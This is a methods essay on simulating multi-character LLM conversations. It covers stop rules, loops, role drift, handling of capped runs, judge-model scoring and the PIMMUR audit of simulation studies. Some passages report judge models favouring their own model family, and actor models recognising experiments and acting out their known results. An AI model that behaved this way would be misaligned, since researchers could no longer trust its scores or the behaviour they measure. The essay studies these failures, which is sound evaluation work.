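Each rule can fail in the house sale. When Ana asks Ben at turn 15 whether he wants to tell them anything, he may say nothing while his sisters wait for an answer. Sotopia's silence rule, which suits its two-character scenes better, would end the run at the third silent turn, just before Ben might have confessed.

AutoGen can stop a conversation when a message contains chosen text. If that text is "agreed", the conversation would also stop if Ben said, "The three of us have never agreed on anything."

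An outside judge model interprets messages better but may receive too little of the conversation. In *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues between personas, the judge receives only the last few messages. It may end the conversation only if the user's last message shows clear closure, such as "that helps", and contains no question. Carla could therefore end the scene before anyone has voted by saying "thanks, that helps" about an estate agent's fees. If she asked "Same time next Sunday?" as everyone was leaving, the question would keep the scene going.

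*DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients. To guard against early endings, its software ignores the end signal until the conversation has at least ten turns.

Ending a simulated conversation only when a character says goodbye is a poor rule. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that only 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations in three chatbot datasets included a farewell. However, it is easier to close an app without saying goodbye than to leave a family member that way.

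### Conversations that go round in circles

When a rule ends a conversation too late, the characters have to keep talking after they run out of things to say. In an example from the AutoGen documentation, one agent writes a haiku and another reviews it. After the reviewer approves the poem, the writer thanks it for its "kind words and approval" and offers further assistance, because the run still has one message left. If the siblings said goodnight at turn 16 under a cap of 20, they could easily spend the last four turns saying it again.

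*Cohesive Conversations* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) examines one day in the simulated town of *Generative Agents*, with 25 residents and 290 conversations. Most of the conversations looked fine individually, but the residents increasingly repeated one another, and by the end of the day all of them were "collaborating" with someone. Errors also spread. For example, Jennifer told John that she wasn't interested in politics, but John later told Giorgio that she was running for mayor. Ending a conversation doesn't remove such errors, because the characters remember them in the next one.

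The team then generated the conversations again with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the original town. Each conversation ended when a character had no reply or after 16 turns. The baseline, which wrote three candidates for every message and kept the best, averaged 15.5 turns, compared with 9.6 in the original. About half or more of the baseline conversations must have reached the limit, since any that ended early had at most 15 turns. Choosing the best of three candidates may have made it rare for a character to have no reply. A system that checked each message for repetition, contradictions and invented facts, and rewrote it if necessary, averaged 10.3 turns.

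In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda et al., 2025), two models answered each other for 50 messages without any instructions. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. One began with train stations at night and ended in a list of places the speaker likes to go: the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library. This is an extreme case because both were older base models with no training as chat assistants, and each received only the other's latest output, so neither could detect that it was repeating something from ten messages earlier.

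Newer chat models drift in less obvious ways. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics, with one agent assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. When both agents were the same model, their messages moved towards an end state typical of that model, whatever the topic. A judge model scored two copies of Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, at 0.837 out of 1 for agreement and 0.028 for rebuttal, despite their opposing roles. Grok 4.1 scored 0.123 for agreement.

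Ko and Geiping also describe a well-known case from 2025, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

When two different models debated, they usually influenced each other. Their last messages were on average 23.6% closer in meaning than the last messages of each model debating itself. Partners of Claude Haiku 4.5 began to comment more on the conversation itself, and partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. Several models softened their assigned positions, though Grok kept its strong stance throughout. GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it.

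A late agreement between Ana and Ben is therefore weak evidence that one persuaded the other, at least until the researcher has checked whether characters played by the same actor model also end up agreeing when they have no reason to.

### Characters who lose their role

Characters can also drift into someone else's voice, sometimes an assistant's. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), agents meant to make small talk became wordier and less coherent as the conversation went on, and one told its partner to "feel free to ask" if it could help with anything else.

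An agent may also start talking like its partner. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino et al., 2025), customer agents negotiated with sellers of hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. In one run, the customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted. Agents adopted their partner's voice in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-5 was among the least affected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected. Reasoning lowered the rate only slightly, to 32.8% from 37.7% without it. Making agents state their role in a separate field with every message reduced the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested with this method.

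The role switch came at turn 7.6 on average. Negotiations with a switch lasted 9.6 turns on average, and those without one lasted 8.7, so a much shorter cap on turns would have prevented many of these failures but also cut off many negotiations. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that confused roles don't make agents stop early, although a longer conversation also gives an agent more chances to lose its role.

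### Detecting a loop

A stop rule can look for repetition directly. Maiti and colleagues turn each message into a vector *v* that represents its meaning, and calculate the distance between consecutive messages:

*D*ₜ = 1 − cos(*v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₋₁)

If *D* stays below a cutoff for three steps in a row, the program marks the conversation as a loop. The team set the cutoff by comparing the results with conversations they had labelled by hand.

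A detector that compares consecutive messages works when both speakers repeat the same thing. But if Ana keeps saying that they should rent the house out and Ben keeps saying that they should sell it, consecutive messages differ and the detector misses the repetition. Comparing each message with the same character's previous one would catch it. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of map assistants, instead lets the simulated user give up after two consecutive replies with no new information.

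Real siblings also repeat themselves, so a loop in the conversation may mark the point at which a real family would lose patience, rather than a software failure. The log should label such a run "stalled" and keep it separate from walkouts, since no character decided to leave.

### What to do with runs that hit the cap

Suppose a researcher runs 100 negotiations between the siblings with a cap of 20 turns. In 40 they agree, 25 end with someone walking out, and 35 hit the cap. The agreement rate depends on how the researcher treats those 35:

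| Treatment of the capped runs | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Drop them | 40 / 65 | 62% |
| Treat them as unfinished | From 40 / 100 to (40 + 35) / 100 | Between 40% and 75% |

Conversations that run out of turns should count as failures if the question is whether the siblings agree within 20 turns and that limit represents a deadline in the scene, for instance because Ben's buyer is waiting for an answer tonight. In that case, the characters should know about the deadline. *Automated Social Science* shows its agents a live count of the statements left. Such a countdown could well produce last-minute deals, so it should appear only in scenes where real people would feel the same pressure.

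Many papers count capped runs as failures without discussing it. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) simulated job negotiations in *SOTOPIA-S4*, a newer version of Sotopia that can also stop when characters reach their goals. They recorded 1 for an agreement and 0 otherwise. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95% of runs and disagreeable ones in none. A 0 could mean that the candidate rejected the offer or was still negotiating when the run stopped. The disagreeable candidates still averaged 4,180 out of a possible 8,400 points, so the scoring must have given points for something other than a deal.

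Dropping the capped runs means assuming that they would have split the same way as the finished ones. This is usually wrong because siblings who nearly agree at the start tend to finish early, which leaves the difficult cases among the capped runs. Dropping a run is justified when something unrelated to the conversation, such as a server crash, interrupted it.

*DischargeBench* follows this principle by excluding runs that end in system failures, but it counts prompts that grew too long for the model as system failures. Long conversations are the most likely to cause this error, so it works much like a cap on conversation length, and excluding those runs removes some of the longest conversations.

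The harm also depends on how many runs are excluded. Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only the 93.2% of runs that ended in a completed transaction. If agents switched roles in 35% of those, the rate for all runs would be between 33% and 39%, whatever happened in the rest. The range is far wider in the siblings' case, with 35% of runs unfinished.

Treating the capped runs as unfinished, or "censored" in statistical terms, is right when the researcher wants to know whether the siblings would eventually agree. The walkouts are not censored, because a sister who has gone home can't agree later that evening. The range of 40% to 75% needs no assumptions, but the later turns can help narrow it. Suppose 45 runs were still going after turn 14, and by turn 20 two of these had ended in agreement and eight in a walkout. If the remaining 35 split in the same ratio, seven would agree, for a total of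 47%. This is a guess about turns that nobody has simulated, and some of those runs might never end.

### Reporting the ending

A paper should give the exact stop rule, including who knows about the cap, and the share of runs that ended for each reason. AutoGen already stores a stop reason with every result. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) records six stop reasons: the customer reached the goal, the turns ran out, the customer gave up, the agent failed, the simulator failed, or the opening message was missing. Readers can use categories like these to recalculate the rate with some endings counted differently.

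The results should also appear at two different caps. Suppose the researcher lets the 35 unfinished negotiations continue to turn 40, and five more end in agreement and 20 in a walkout:

| | Cap of 20 | Cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 40 | 45 |
| Walkout | 25 | 45 |
| Still talking | 35 | 10 |
| Agreement rate, capped runs as failures | 40% | 45% |
| Agreement rate, capped runs dropped | 62% | 50% |
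| Possible range, capped runs as unfinished | 40–75% | 45–55% |

The rate that excludes capped runs falls by 12 points, although no sibling changed their mind about an agreement. Results under the second cap also show that most of the long negotiations end badly, which results under the first cap only suggested.

Continuing saved runs takes less compute than starting new ones, and AutoGen can resume a conversation where it stopped. To get results for a shorter limit, such as ten turns, the researcher can cut the existing transcripts at that turn. This doesn't work if the characters saw a countdown, because they would have acted differently if it had started at ten.

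Changing the turn cap sometimes has little effect on scores. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026), a test of social skills in scenes with images, compared runs of 9, 12 and 15 turns on 60 scenarios. The score for managing the interaction rose from 54.80 at 9 turns to 58.17 at 15, while the score for expressing an assigned role stayed at about 96. A reader can therefore trust the role score at any of these lengths, but needs to check the cap before comparing the interaction score with another paper's.

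One ending in the house sale fits none of the usual categories. At turn 18, Carla says that it is late, and the three arrange to meet again next Sunday. That ends the meeting, so the run is complete for a study of how family meetings end, but it is unfinished for a study of whether the house gets sold, even though it never reached the cap.

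## Scoring the finished transcript

When the siblings go home without a decision, the researcher still has a transcript to score. There are at least four things to score it on:

- *Fidelity:* does each character behave like the person in the profile?
- *Story quality:* does the scene develop and hold together?
- *Goal achievement:* did each character get what their private motive asks for?
- *Realism:* would real people in this position talk and act like this?

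These can easily conflict. If the siblings vote to sell at turn 14 without opening the desk, Ben has achieved his goal and Carla, who wanted to read the papers first, has not. Both may have behaved as their profiles suggest. As a story, the scene is disappointing because the locked drawer never matters. A judge model can offer only an impression of whether real siblings would have voted so soon, because that is a question about how people behave.

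### Separate scores for separate questions

Sotopia scores each character on seven dimensions: believability, relationship, knowledge, secret-keeping, social rules, financial outcomes and goal achievement (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*). For Ben, the judge model would assess whether he is plausible, how he now gets on with his sisters, what he has learned, whether the deposit stayed secret, whether he broke any social rules, whether he gained or lost money, and whether he got his vote.

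Sun and colleagues used these scores to train a model, and they print the judge's verdicts on two attempts at the same bargaining scene, from different points in training. The seller needs $17.30, and the buyer, Samuel, won't pay that much. Neither attempt ended in a sale.

| Dimension | Step 1 of training | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement | 1 | 3 |
| Relationship | −1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 6 |
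| Believability | 7 | 7 |
| Financial outcomes | 0 | −2 |

The separate scores show that the seller became friendlier and learned more about Samuel but still couldn't close the deal. They also show that the judge was inconsistent, treating the missing sale as neutral at step 1 and as a loss at step 100.

Combining the dimensions into one number can hide a serious weakness. Sun and colleagues found that models became worse at keeping secrets when trained on a single combined reward, and that written feedback on the separate dimensions better preserved their ability to keep them.

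In *MPCEval*, Zhang and colleagues separately score who speaks, what the message contains and whether it fits the speaker's earlier messages, and they give no overall score. If Carla suddenly argued for Ana's rental plan, she might be speaking at a sensible moment and making a sensible argument, but the message wouldn't fit what she had said before. They also use different measures for a single next message and for a whole conversation. Human-written conversations did not score best on every measure, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a conversation is more human.

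### How CoSER deducts points

Wang and colleagues score CoSER's scenes on four scales:

- *Anthropomorphism* covers whether characters seem human, with goals of their own, some emotional depth and an understanding of others.
- *Character fidelity* covers whether their language, knowledge, personality and relationships match the book.
- *Storyline quality* covers whether the conversation develops naturally and makes logical sense.
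- *Storyline consistency* covers whether characters react as they do in the original conversation.

None of the four scores measures whether characters achieve their goals, and the anthropomorphism score only roughly measures realism. Its rubric penalises characters who lack initiative or say everything they feel, though many real people behave in these ways.

For each scale, a separate call gives the judge model the transcript, the profiles, a plot summary and the original conversation. The judge lists every flaw it finds and rates its severity *v* from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). With *n* turns in the scene,

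score = 100 − 5 · Σ*v* + 1.5 · *n*

The last term corrects for length, since a longer conversation is likely to contain more flaws. In 1,200 simulated scenes, the uncorrected score fell by about 1.59 points with each extra round, so Wang and colleagues add back 1.5 points per turn.

One of their published examples is a scene from *Pride and Prejudice* in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays Elizabeth Bennet and her father. GPT-4o, the judge, listed four flaws in storyline consistency:

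| Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|
| Mr Bennet is less sarcastic and more sincere than in the book. | 3 |
| Elizabeth talks openly about her changed feelings for Mr Darcy. | 3 |
| The scene ends with her declaring affection for Darcy. | 4 |
| Mr Bennet is tender and concerned instead of amused. | 4 |

The severities add up to 14. The published score is 60, which fits a scene of 20 turns: 100 − 5 × 14 + 1.5 × 20 = 60.

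This also settles a discrepancy in the paper, whose appendix omits the factor of 5 from the formula. Without it, this scene would score above 86 whatever its length. Sun and colleagues, who reran the benchmark in 2026, also include the factor and limit the score to between 0 and 100.

The length correction can reward padding. If the siblings spend four extra turns saying goodnight, the correction adds 6 points, while a judge that lists the repetition as one minor flaw deducts only 5. The correction is also justified only if long conversations score lower because of bias in the judging. They may really get worse, for instance because the characters start repeating themselves.

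Another weakness is that the judge can penalize one decision by the actor model several times. In the *Pride and Prejudice* scene, the judge marks Elizabeth's openness about her feelings as a flaw on all four scales. The rubric requires some reactions that differ from the book to be counted under both fidelity and consistency. The four scores are therefore less independent than they look. *TRACE Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem, "criterion entanglement", in which a judge mixes fluency, length, theatricality and fidelity to the character into one overall impression.

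### The same scenes scored by people

To check the judge, Wang and colleagues asked three people to score seven models from 1 to 10 on 60 scenes. Each person took 20 scenes, so apparently each scene had only one scorer. Comparing the seven versions of a scene took about 15 minutes. The table also shows the scores from three judge models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the other models are from 2024 or early 2025.

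| Actor model | People (1–10) | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER 70B | 6.8 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 58.5 | 48.4 | 46.1 |
| CoSER 8B | 4.6 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 45.9 |
| Abab7-preview | 4.5 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.1 | 52.8 | 35.9 | 40.5 |

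People clearly preferred CoSER 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o put itself first.

Wang and colleagues then measured how often a judge and a person preferred the same one of two models, excluding near-ties. GPT-4o agreed with people 68.6% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 65.1% and DeepSeek-R1 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the length correction lowered GPT-4o's agreement to 64.5%, so the correction seems to help overall.

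BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference, reached 75.3%, well above GPT-4o. This is a poor result for GPT-4o, but it doesn't make BLEU a good measure of acting. The CoSER models learned from novels and write more like them, so they get by far the highest BLEU scores. People liked CoSER 70B best, so BLEU gets many of the comparisons right. But it also ranks CoSER 8B far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which people clearly disagreed with.

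With only one person per scene, the test can't show how often two people would agree, so DeepSeek-R1's 77.5% might be close to the best possible result or far below it.

### Does GPT-4o favour its own family?

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o ranks GPT models too high because of self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own writing. A fair test of this has to account for the tendency of some judges to give every model higher scores. *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning benchmark, takes the gap between two judges' scores for one judge's own model family and subtracts the gap between their scores for all other families.

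The same calculation on the scores above gives mixed results. GPT-4o scored the two GPT models 13.5 points higher on average than DeepSeek-R1 did, and the other five models 9.3 points higher, a difference of 4.2 points in favor of its own family. Compared with DeepSeek-V3's scores, GPT-4o's were 12.4 points higher for the GPT models and 12.7 points higher for the rest, so this comparison shows no such advantage. Part of the 4.2-point difference may also come from GPT-4o's narrow range of scores, which raises the scores of weak models such as GPT-3.5.

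GPT-4o's ranking disagreed with human judgements, but self-preference is only one possible cause. DeepSeek-V3 also ranked GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it comes from a different developer. In *MA-Bench*, which uses newer judges, no judge favoured its own model family by more than 0.03, which is less than the uncertainty in any single model's score. Those judges scored planning documents, however, and judges may behave differently with role-play.

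### Newer scores and newer judges

Later CoSER scores are hard to compare with the original ones. Sun and colleagues report 65.9 out of 100 for GPT-5.4, but they also used GPT-5.4 as the judge and scored only a sample of 100 scenes. GPT-4o's original score of 59.95 came from a different judge and all 200 scenes, so the six-point difference is weak evidence of progress.

In *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the judge but let conversations run for 30 turns and had GPT-4o play the other characters. GPT-4o scored 54.8, five points below its score in the original CoSER results. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.1, about level with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 59.2. But their figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 match the original CoSER results to the decimal on every scale, so they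 probably come from the older 20-turn runs. If so, the comparison with Gemini isn't fair.

*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gives a more recent ranking, based on conversations between one simulated user and one character. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, CoSER 70B scored below GLM-5.1, the leading open-weight model, even though CoSER was trained specifically for role-play. Claude Opus 4.8 was best for two of the five simulated users, and three other models were best for one each.

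Newer LLM judges sometimes agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-playing answers correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

Longer conversations seem to be harder to score. In *CPO* (2025), five people compared 200 pairs of multi-turn dialogues. Even when all five agreed, DeepSeek-R1 picked the same dialogue only 73.9% of the time, and model judges did worse when the people disagreed. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among three judge models on role-play, with a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

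*PersonaEval* (2025) tests a more basic skill: whether a judge can tell from context who is speaking. It concludes that language models are not yet "human enough" to judge role-play, though reasoning ability helps. A researcher could easily run a similar check on the house sale by removing the names and asking the judge which lines are Ben's, since a judge that confuses Ben with Ana can't sensibly score how faithful either is.

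### What the judge should read

Wang and colleagues remove the characters' private thoughts before the judge reads a scene. This makes sense for scoring the conversation, because the other characters can't see those thoughts either. If the judge could read Ben's "I feel terrible about lying to them", it might credit him with emotional depth even though nothing he said or did showed any.

Hiding private information from the judge can also make it misread the transcript. CoSER's printed judge prompt has fields for the profiles and the original conversation but not for the motives. Suppose Ben lies at turn 5, saying the desk key is lost, and then takes it out of his jacket at turn 16. A judge that isn't told what he is hiding could list the lie as a contradiction.

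Whether the judge sees the characters' private motives and thoughts should depend on what it is scoring. To score goal achievement or secret-keeping, it needs the motives, because the dialogue alone doesn't establish what Ben wanted or was hiding. To score story quality, it should read what the audience will read. For fidelity, it makes sense to score the scene once with the thoughts and once without. If a new actor model scores higher only when the judge reads the thoughts, it has become better at writing monologues but not necessarily at playing the character among other people.

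*ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's action and reasoning separately in a test of single answers. For each situation, the judge receives a reference action and a reference thought. It compares the model's action with the first and its reasoning with the second, then checks whether the reference thought could have led to the model's action. A model can get credit for the right action even if its reasons are wrong, and the scores show which part failed.

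### Is it an error to depart from the novel?

CoSER's storyline consistency scale treats the original conversation as the standard. This is reasonable, since the author's own scene is the best evidence of how the character would react. The original also gives the judge something to compare with, and without it, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 68.6% to 64.3%.

But a simulated scene normally starts with no lines from the book, so many conversations could follow. If Elizabeth's first answer differs from the one in the book, her father has to respond to it, and his original lines may no longer make sense. He can then lose points on the consistency scale for reacting properly to what she said.

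The original scene appears to be the one in which Mr Bennet laughs over a letter about Elizabeth's rumoured engagement to Darcy. Two chapters later, after Darcy has proposed again, she tells her father in tears that she loves Darcy, and Mr Bennet is serious and concerned. The behaviours that the judge penalised, her openness and his seriousness, are therefore in character, but in the transcript they come too early, before Elizabeth knows what Darcy intends.

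*ArcANE* is designed to detect timing errors like this. It has 4,854 test situations based on 19 novels and puts the same situation to a character at different stages of the story. In one, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help after ten years. Harry is expected to refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and accept near the end. Song and colleagues use the expected answer as a reference point and give partial credit for other responses that fit the character.

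A departure should therefore count as an error only if it conflicts with the character's knowledge, motives or personality at that point. A judge could check this by reading the profile, the motive and the scene so far, but not the next line of the book, and deciding whether the character could say the new line. Ben hopes the deposit never comes up, so it fits his character both to confess in the original house sale and to keep quiet in a rerun. It would be an error if he cheerfully mentioned the deposit in his first message with no reason to.

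Better judge models may score almost as well without the original dialogue as a reference. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with people was 77.5% with the reference and 77.2% without it. In another test without the reference, the same judge gave the novelists' own dialogue an average of 85.1 and GPT-4o's versions 76.2. The judge may have recognised some of the famous books, which would make it easier to tell the two apart. Even the novelists' dialogue scored about 15 points below 100, so 100 is not a realistic target.

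### Variation between runs, scenes and judges

The score from a single run depends partly on luck. The same actor model can write a scene better or worse next time, some scenes suit it more than others, and a different judge may reward a different style.

Wang and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times. GPT-4o's average over 200 scenes varied by ±0.50, which corresponds to about 7 points for a single scene (0.50 × √200) if the scenes vary independently. Llama 3.1 8B's average varied by ±1.20, or about 17 points per scene. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a house-sale scene that scores 62 with GPT-4o could plausibly score 55 or 69 when rerun with nothing changed.

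Win rates can be less stable than average scores, because a small change in score can turn a narrow win into a loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score varied by ±0.95, while its win rate against GPT-3.5 was 58.17% ± 8.00.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In the table of seven models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o by 6.4 points when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge, but loses by 2.3 points when GPT-4o is the judge and by 5.4 when DeepSeek-V3 is. *Claw-Eval* (2026) changed both the simulated user and the judge in agent tasks and found a steadier ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in all three setups, although its score ranged from 50.0 to 68.4.

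To compare two actor models, a researcher can use *S* scenes, run each one *R* times and have *J* judges score every transcript. In simplified form, the variance of the average difference between the models is

Var = σ²_scene / *S* + σ²_run / (*S* · *R*) + σ²_judge / *J*

Each σ is the standard deviation that one source contributes to the difference between the two models' scores. A judge adds to this variation if it scores one model's style higher, but not if it is equally strict with both models.

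The three results for Claude and GPT-4o give a σ_judge of about 6 points. Suppose σ_scene is 12 and σ_run is 10. The typical error is the square root of the variance:

| Design | Scenes | Runs | Judges | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, many scenes | 12²/200 = 0.7 | 10²/200 = 0.5 | 6²/1 = 36 | 6.1 points |
| Three judges, fewer scenes | 12²/50 = 2.9 | 10²/50 = 2.0 | 6²/3 = 12 | 4.1 points |

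The second design is more accurate even though it uses a quarter as many simulated scenes, because extra scenes can't average out one judge's preferences. More judges help only if they don't all share the same bias, so some human scores are necessary.

*PersonaArena* (2026) uses several judges and starts a debate when they strongly disagree. A referee model then sets the final score. The judges' original scores should still be published, because a scene that got 80 from one judge and 40 from another is different from one that got 60 from both.

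The house sale has only one scene, so *S* is 1 and the scene term stays at its full size no matter how many times the researcher runs that scene. A hundred runs with several judges could show fairly precisely which of two models plays these three siblings better. The researcher would have to write scenes about other families to find out which model is better at family arguments in general.

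## What the simulations show about people

Suppose the siblings agree to sell the house in 70 of 100 runs, and a researcher wants to conclude that most real siblings in this position would sell too. A realistic transcript can't establish that. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The characters differ from one another as real people do.
2. What they say influences what the others think and do.
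3. The prompt does not dictate the result.
4. The actor model does not recognise the experiment and act out its known result.
5. The outcome matches data on people.

(Each character must also receive only its own information, and the result must survive a change in speaking order.)

The other four premises matter even when the simulation matches human data, because a match in one case is more likely to carry over to another if the characters made their decision for roughly the reasons people do. Researchers learn nothing new from the simulation if they already know how often such siblings sell. They want it for cases without human data, such as a family in which Ben is hiding a debt instead of a deposit.

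### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, revised in September) examines similar conditions in 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. Its name is an acronym of its six principles.

| Principle | What a study needs | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents with different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents that react to one another or to a shared environment | 92.6% |
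| Memory | Agents that retain information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | A prompt that does not push agents towards the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | A purpose that models cannot work out from the instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | A comparison with data on people | 36.1% |

These percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. Overall, 91.1% of the studies clearly failed at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six.

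The high scores at the top of the table are less meaningful than they seem because the criteria are easy to meet. A study meets the profile criterion if its agents have a single attribute, such as an occupation, and the interaction criterion if one agent's output reaches another. It can meet both even if its agents all reason alike and the messages they receive don't affect their output.

### Similar characters who may not be listening

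*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities. Its 640 characters had the profiles of Korean citizens, including a life story, and answered policy questions from national surveys. Two characters of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way.

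The characters also got the differences between groups wrong. When one group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the characters differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the lack of variety the "average persona" problem. Ana, Ben and Carla may all behave like the same reasonable person even though they have different motives.

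Jang and colleagues then had groups of six characters, three on each side, debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the characters changed sides, and they increasingly responded to one another's points. In a control version, each character could see only its own earlier turns. With five of the six models tested, these groups ended with nearly the same split, on average, as those in the original debates. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore did not depend on the other characters.

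*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found a much stronger influence. The experiment used 100 recorded group chats about a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's original answer. With DeepSeek V4 Flash in chat mode, all members gave the same final answer in 31% of groups when they couldn't read one another's messages and in 87% when they could. In reasoning mode, the figures were 91% and 100%.

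Whether characters influence each other can therefore depend on a single model's settings, so researchers have to test for influence in each simulation. In the house sale, they could rerun the scene without passing Ben's messages to his sisters. If Ana and Carla vote the same way as before, Ben probably did not persuade them.

### When the prompt contains the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reproduced five published simulations, changing the parts that broke its rules. One of the original studies tested whether groups of agents show human-like confirmation bias when fake news spreads. Its prompt told the agents that humans often have this bias and that they should show it too. On average, 56.1% of the agents believed the fake news with that instruction, compared with 32.8% without it.

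Much of the effect therefore came from the prompt, but the 32.8% figure is not necessarily closer to how people behave. Without the instruction, agents often rejected false scientific claims by using facts from their training, such as basic geography, which many people might not think to do.

Another study passed a message along a chain of 15 agents that were told to repeat it as accurately as possible. When the auditors removed this instruction, the meaning changed significantly faster. They also report no statistically significant difference between the version without the instruction and one that told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that those two versions are alike, because the estimated difference between them was larger than the difference between the version without the instruction and the original (0.044 against 0.011), but much less certain.

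Six language models judged whether the prompts in all 576 studies steered the agents, and on average they flagged 50.6% of the studies. These judgements are the audit's weakest part, because on the 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' agreement with them averaged only 0.49 (Cohen's kappa). The models often objected to assigned personality traits, which the human judges accepted as a way to make agents differ.

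Individual models flagged from 27% to 72% of the prompts. The two that agreed best with people, both at 0.61, flagged 45% and 52%. So "about half" is a reasonable estimate for the field, but the verdict on any single study is much less reliable.

### When the model knows the experiment

The same six models, which include GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read each study's instructions and correctly identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the different selection of studies.

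The models recognised famous experiments most easily. They identified 95% of the studies that used games about dividing money, compared with 54% of the studies of negotiation and 44% of the studies of group deliberation.

A model that identifies an experiment when asked may not think of it while playing a character, but in one of the reproductions, agents mentioned the relevant theory in their reasoning. The original study tested Fritz Heider's idea that relationships among three people tend towards balance, as when two friends share an enemy. The model received a prompt listing who liked whom and had to say whether an agent's new opinion of another would be positive or negative. When agents had to infer from conversation who was friendly, the share of balanced relations fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

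Conversation alone made almost no difference. The share fell by 14 percentage points when the agents had varied profiles and by 26 when the prompt no longer revealed the theory.

The result should also be compared with chance. The study counted three friends, three enemies, or two friends with a common enemy as balanced. If a coin toss decided whether each pair were friends or enemies, five of the eight possible combinations would be balanced, or 62.5%. The original 60.7% may therefore not show any tendency towards balance. The lower figure fits what the auditors saw in the transcripts, where agents often stayed friends with two people who disliked each other.

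In a study of herd behaviour, the prompt told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer. When the auditors replaced this with a round-table discussion, the agent became less likely to switch answers, with the odds of switching about 1.5 times as high in the original version.

The fifth result largely held up. In a simulation of a growing social network, new agents saw how many friends everyone had and chose whom to befriend. A few agents ended up with far more friends than the rest. The same broad pattern appeared when the auditors hid the numbers and let agents get to know each other in one-to-one conversations. The exponents of the two distributions, 1.90 and 2.13, did not differ significantly, but with only 300 agents instead of the original 2,500, the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

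These five reproductions show that a result can depend heavily on one sentence or on a recognisable set-up. They can't show how often published findings would fail, because the auditors chose studies that broke their rules.

Disguising an experiment can show how recognizing it affects the agents' behavior. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed unanimously. But the share that agreed on the right answer fell from 84.0% to 24.7%, and 74.0% agreed on a wrong one. Familiarity with the puzzle probably helped the agents find the right answer, but it does not explain why they agreed so often.

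### Simulated groups beside recorded ones

Shao's experiment also compared agents directly with people. Of the 45 groups where every person had posted at least one message, 51.1% ended with all members giving the same answer. Agents reached the same answer in 85.2% of these groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

The restriction to 45 groups matters because about a fifth of the people never posted, while only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent. If the silent members' old answers count, human agreement across all 100 groups is 24.0%, which makes the gap look much larger than it is in groups where everyone took part.

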